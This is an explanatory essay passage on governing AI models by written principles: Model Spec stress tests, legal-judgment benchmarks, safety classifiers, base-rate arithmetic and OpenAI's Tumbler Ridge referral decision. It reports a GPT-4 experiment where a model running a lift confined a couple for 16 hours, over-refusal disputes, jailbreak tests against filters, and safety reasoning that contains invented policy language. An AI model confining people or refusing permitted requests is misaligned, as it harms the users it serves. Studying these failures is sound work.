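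Principles that are better explained still have to be trained into a model. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses the constitution to create synthetic training data (examples that a model generates). So one model's reading of the document shapes what the next model learns from it. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Stress tests of the Model Spec

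Zhang, Sleight and colleagues searched for requests on which written principles give AI models poor guidance in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or were in its fellowship programme. They tested OpenAI's Model Spec because no other developer had published anything as detailed at the time.

Researchers used language models to write more than 400,000 requests, each of which set two values against each other. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve costs. Twelve models answered, and the researchers rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They measured disagreement between the models by how much these ratings varied.

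Three judge models then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Spec. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers for 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and for 5.1% of the requests on which the OpenAI models had disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all fail, the Spec may not allow any good answer. For example, if a user requests information that could serve either research or an attack, refusing goes against the Spec's instruction to assume the best of users, and answering may go against the safety rules.

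That is plausible for some of these requests, but OpenAI may also have trained all five models badly, or the judges may have misread the Spec. The judges often disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 found a problem in 48% of answers and OpenAI's o3 in 36%. They agreed 68% of the time, compared with about 51% if each had found problems at random at those rates.

The judges' disagreements resemble arguments between lawyers. In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge approved because the Spec allows a model to push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Another judge found a violation because the Spec lets users transform even sensitive text that they supply. Both relied on real passages in the Spec, and nobody had the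 authority to decide which passage prevails.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the Spec sometimes allows answers of very different quality. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain homemade firearms. Some suggested safer forms of protection and others offered no alternatives, but the judges passed them all. This criticism is weaker. Negligence law also allows many ways of driving, some much better than others, because it sets a minimum. The Spec is not defective just because two different answers comply with it, and a developer that wants the more helpful answer can say so.

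### Rigid and loose judgments

A model that applies a standard can err by following the text mechanically or by inventing grounds. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes these errors. The researchers collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and had lawyers write three judgments for each: the one the court gave, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. Models then decided 128 of the cases from the evidence, statutes and comparable precedents. The researchers recorded which of the three judgments each model's outcome and sentence were closest to.

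Four commercial models came closest to the real judgment in 84% to 94% of cases, and GPT-5.6 did best. Of their 53 combined misses, 39 were closer to the rigid judgment. Three publicly downloadable models came closest to the real judgment in 34% to 66% of cases. Of their 185 combined misses, 125 were closer to the unsupported judgment.

The strongest models seldom decide differently from a court, and when they do, they tend to be too rigid. The evidence for this pattern is fairly good for the commercial models as a group but not for each one, since GPT-5.6 missed only eight cases. The comparison also does not assess the models' reasoning, so a model could reach the court's sentence for a bad reason. The researchers removed names and outcomes, but the cases were public, so a large model may have been trained on some of them.

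### Appeal and precedent

A language model has an advantage over every risk score described earlier because it could read the letter from Ana's surgeon, which the licensing agency's model could not take into account, and compare it with the crash reports. It could also give Ana a written reason for the decision, although that reason, like a human judge's, may not be what produced the decision.

But a model can read a standard in context and still interpret it poorly. He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and now a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside. It was still holding them 16 hours later, after they had shouted for help and tried to force the doors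 open. It had counted confinement as a possible harm but rated the virus as worse.

A court could have overruled that reading. A chatbot user who gets an unreasonable refusal can rephrase the request or complain to the company. The company may retrain the model on a corrected answer, but, unlike with a precedent, nothing specifies which other cases the correction covers. Buyl and colleagues add that courts develop the law gradually, which leaves time to correct a bad ruling, while a model can repeat a bad interpretation in millions of conversations at once.

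Researchers have proposed substitutes for some of these institutions. He et al. suggest checking principles before training, as courts check statutes. A developer could reject a principle that is too vague to guide anyone, such as an instruction to choose the "most worthwhile" response, and flag principles that contradict each other. Buyl et al. want annotators to record why they preferred an answer, and developers to publish how often annotators depart from the principles. Zhang et al. would use disagreements between judges to find the passages that need a definition or an example.

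In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) proposes relying more directly on law. Like Hart, Nay thinks nobody can write rules for every situation in advance, and argues that legal standards already let people apply shared expectations to new situations. Models could learn these standards from the large record of how courts have applied them. When a standard is unclear, a court can settle what it requires, or legal experts can do so provisionally. Law has a better claim to legitimacy than a company's own principles, since voters have some control over it. But courts rarely rule on the kinds of requests people make to chatbots, such as putting a Holocaust memoir into emojis.

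Case-based guidance would fill such gaps by deciding specific cases. In *Case Law Grounding*, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang propose using past decisions as precedents to guide both people and AI systems. For the memoir, a panel might decide that the user may have the rewrite because the text belongs to the family, and that a model may mention its doubts but may not refuse. A model later asked to turn a grandfather's war diary into a rap could look up that decision and apply the same reason. The decision might not cover a stranger's diary found online, because the reason depends on family ownership.

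Tu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that experience of similar cases helps. The system they built around one of the weaker models raised the share of the model's judgments that were closest to the court's from 55% to 85%. The system included notes on how courts had treated comparable circumstances, and without them its errors shifted towards the rigid judgment. However, other parts of the system, including the step that established the facts, mattered more to its accuracy. The notes also recorded which circumstances tended to go with which outcomes, but not the reasons that a precedent would include.

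Precedents for models would have the usual weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the panel, and a model may treat two cases as similar because of their wording when the reason for the decision applies to only one. The precedents would also be binding only if the developer checked that its models followed them. This is easier to check for software than for courts, because the developer could run every decided case through a new model before releasing it, along with variations such as the stranger's diary, and publish the ones it gets wrong.

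## Safety filters that apply a written policy

Training a chatbot on written principles changes what it tends to answer, but cannot guarantee that it will refuse when it should. Developers therefore also run filters, which are separate classifiers that read conversations and block an answer or alert staff. Like the licensing agency's model, a filter applies a written policy using a score and a cutoff, but it may have to decide millions of cases a day.

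### Training a filter on examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a constitution that lists permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers used software to create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and added harmless conversations from contractors.

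They trained two classifiers on the result. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate goes above the cutoff, the answer stops mid-sentence.

The model that wrote the examples applied the constitution, and the two classifiers learned from those examples without applying the constitution themselves. If someone asks how chemists discovered a banned compound, the score depends on which examples the question most resembles. The list of permitted content therefore matters, and Sharma and colleagues say that spelling out what is allowed is essential for limiting needless refusals.

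On real traffic, the filters raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260, and increased the computing power needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. With the filters, the chatbot refused more than 95% of a set of test attempts to get past its safeguards, compared with 14% without them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both drawbacks. Their classifiers read each answer together with the request. A model that needs less compute screens every exchange, and a better model examines only those the first finds suspicious. In one version, the first model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which read only about a tenth of the traffic. Compared with running the second model on everything, the first stage therefore used about 33% as much compute and the second about 10%, so the first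 accounted for about 77% of the total.

The researchers then replaced the first model with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot computes anyway while writing. The probe gives each token a raw score *z*. To keep one odd word from condemning a whole answer, the researchers trained it on the average over the latest *M* tokens:

*z̄*<sub>t</sub> = (*z*<sub>t</sub> + *z*<sub>t−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>t−M+1</sub>) / *M*

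The formula from the New York weapon-stop model then turns this average into a probability of harm. Suppose four tokens score −4, −4, 2 and −4. Their average of −2.5 gives a probability of about 8%, while the third token alone would give 88%.

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and cost a fortieth as much to run as a single classifier that read everything.

Cunningham and colleagues set the main cutoff for the earlier versions so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Like Virginia's target of diverting 25% of offenders, this fixes how many people the cutoff affects. The classifiers' cutoffs do not come from a judgment about how likely harm must be to justify a refusal. Flagging a fixed share of conversations is a reasonable way to limit the nuisance to users, but nothing in the constitution implies 0.1% rather than 0.2%.

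### Letting the model read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that reads a written policy and a piece of content each time it makes a decision, reasons in writing and gives a verdict. A forum for video gamers could write a paragraph about posts that discuss cheating, test it on recent posts, and edit it if the model flags the wrong ones. To make the same change with a trained classifier, the forum would need new examples and another round of training.

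This is closer to how a court applies a statute, and a reviewer can dispute the written reasoning. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret.

In a test described in the same report, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the verdict under every policy matched the reference answer. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard was correct 46.3% of the time, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures. With ten policies, a model that judged each one correctly 93% of the time would get all ten right only about 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. OpenAI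 concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model reasoning from the policy.

Reading the policy every time is also slow and takes a lot of computing. In some launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing on this kind of reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. The system still has a numerical cutoff, but it now determines which conversations are checked against the policy. A conversation that scores too low never reaches Safety Reasoner, however clearly it breaks the policy.

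### Why most flags are false

In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and in 100 of them the user is seriously planning to kill someone. A filter flags 95 of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others, the same as the total share that Anthropic's weapons filter flagged. It classifies more than 99.9% of conversations correctly.

But 0.05% of nearly 100 million is about 50,000. The filter therefore flags about 50,095 conversations a day, of which only 95, or one in 527, involve a real plan. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

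*b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of real cases the filter flags, and *f* is the share of harmless cases it flags. When *b* is one in a million, even a tiny *f* can make most flags wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million.

A second stage helps a great deal. Suppose a slower model reads every flagged conversation, keeps 80% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the harmless ones.

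| Conversations | Real plans | Harmless | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 95 | 50,000 | 0.19% |
| Kept by the second model | 76 | 500 | 13% |

Staff could read 576 conversations a day, but not 50,095. Most of those 576 are still harmless, and the two stages have missed 24 people with real plans. The second model will help less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, for instance if a realistic murder scene from a novel misleads both.

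Whether so many false flags are acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If it only blocks an answer, a novelist loses a paragraph. If it sends the police to the novelist's home, then under the cost formula, acting on every first-stage flag would be justified only if missing a real plan were more than 526 times as bad as a needless visit. For flags that remain after the second stage, the ratio is about 6.6.

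### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Staff considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's test for a police referral. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

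The classifier had found the right person and people had looked at the case, but accounts of what they thought differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold."

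People suing OpenAI allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the safety staff (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part and says that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

### How a standard became a checklist

"Credible and imminent" is an open standard, like imminent risk in child welfare, but OpenAI seems to have applied it by checking for a list of details. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" in a conversation. She did not reproduce the old criteria, but the change implies that reviewers had expected to see all three. She added that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it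 today.

The list was a sensible place to start. Someone who names a school, owns a rifle and has picked a date is more likely to be serious, and closer to acting, than someone who fantasises about violence. Reviewers can apply a list more consistently than a phrase, and a list also protects users from a reviewer who finds dark writing alarming.

Problems arise when typical evidence of danger becomes the definition of danger. A person may have reason to ask a chatbot about a weapon but no reason to mention a date. If the test requires a date, the reviewer has to treat its absence as a sign that nothing is imminent, although it shows only what she chose to type. An experienced threat assessor might notice that she had returned to the subject every night for a month, but the reviewer can't count this because it isn't on the list of criteria.

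The change would have been hard to see from outside. In April 2026 OpenAI still told the public that it notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." O'Leary used almost the same words for the June 2025 decision, but by her account the same conversations would now lead to the opposite result. Anyone auditing such a policy needs the reviewers' instructions as well as the published standard.

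It is also unclear when the test changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so it may have loosened the test before the shooting. If it did, the June decision stood because nobody reopened it. A company that loosens its test can apply the new version to recently banned accounts, starting with those its reviewers disagreed about.

The word "imminent" may have been a problem even without the list. The attack came eight months after the ban, so if the shooter had not yet planned it in June 2025, a careful reviewer could have correctly concluded that no attack was imminent. The Allegheny tool had the opposite problem, since its two-year window was too long to identify immediate danger. A test of imminence works best if someone keeps watching and can act when the danger gets closer, but after the ban, any new warning signs would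 have appeared in a second account that OpenAI had not connected with the first.

### What a looser test costs

Suppose that reviewers see the conversations of 80 dangerous users and 10,000 harmless ones, most of them writing fiction or venting anger. Each dangerous user has a 50% chance of mentioning a target, and the same chance of mentioning means and timing. For each harmless user, the chances are 10%. (These figures are also invented, and they assume that mentioning one element makes the others no more likely.)

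| Elements needed for a report | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| At least two | 40 | 280 | 12.5% |
| At least one | 70 | 2,710 | 2.5% |

The strict test misses 70 of the 80 dangerous users. Requiring only two elements finds 30 more of them, with nine needless reports for each. Requiring only one finds another 30, with 81 needless reports for each. Many people would accept nine needless reports per dangerous user to prevent a school shooting but hesitate over 81.

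OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases, rather than replacing the three elements with two. This should work better than counting elements if the experts can recognise signs that the list left out. But they face the same trade-off between missed cases and needless reports. As with bail judges, the public is more likely to blame them for a missed case than for a needless report, even if that report sends armed police to the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story.

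The loss of privacy isn't limited to people the police visit. Staff read private conversations to decide which ones to report, and a report gives some of that writing to the state. People who are afraid of their own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that would have urged them to get help. A chat is at least evidence of something the person did, unlike the age and acquaintances used in some police scores, but the filter reads it without anyone first having a reason to suspect the user.

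### The lawsuits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. By then the mother of one badly injured girl had sued the company in British Columbia, and seven families sued in California the same month. In September, 30 more people who had been at the school filed complaints in California, bringing the total there to 37. According to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation.

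OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge cases were in the wrong place. On 18 September it asked the court to dismiss them because they involved British Columbia's policing, mental health care, schools and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days later the province announced its own suit in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*).

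On 7 December, OpenAI made the broader argument to the court that it had no legal duty to warn the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The company contrasted itself with a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person". The psychotherapist's duty also depends on a target, one of the three elements that OpenAI no longer insists on in its own test. If the court accepts the argument, OpenAI's referral policy will remain voluntary, at least for these claims.

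OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company offers these figures as evidence that its safeguards worked, and perhaps they did for each separate answer. But 1,800 refusals to one person form a pattern, which a filter that scores each exchange separately would miss unless someone had also decided to count refusals for each user. Days earlier, a judge had refused to keep all of the conversations secret and allowed only narrow redactions, so outsiders may soon be able to assess what the reviewers saw.

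### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada has no law that requires AI companies to report threats. Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would require operators of the chatbots it covers to give a new Digital Safety Commission a safety plan that describes their reporting practices, but it would stop short of requiring them to report threats. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, the plan would have to disclose the operator's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of content that creates reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to someone else. It would also have to state how many notifications the operator had made, to which police forces and in what circumstances.

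Operators would have to publish the plan without those circumstances, and could also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information. The Commission would therefore see the criteria even if the public did not. But the bill does not require a count of the reports that the police found justified, so nobody could tell whether a company that had made 300 reports was careful or reckless.

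Another clause would require the chatbot to interrupt immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. An operator could reasonably set a much lower cutoff for this response than for a police report.

Privacy is the main objection to the disclosure rule. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the rule will encourage companies to hand sensitive chats to the police, who would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain them. The bill does not order companies to do this, but a company that has just told its regulator how rarely it reports anyone may well feel some pressure to report more. The government's assessment, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches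 among the rights the bill may affect.

MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by 5 December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it will decide which ones pass. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. The Commission would also issue guidelines later on when companies should notify the national police force, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The Commission would have to decide whether the danger must be imminent, a word that the bill's disclosure rule does not use.
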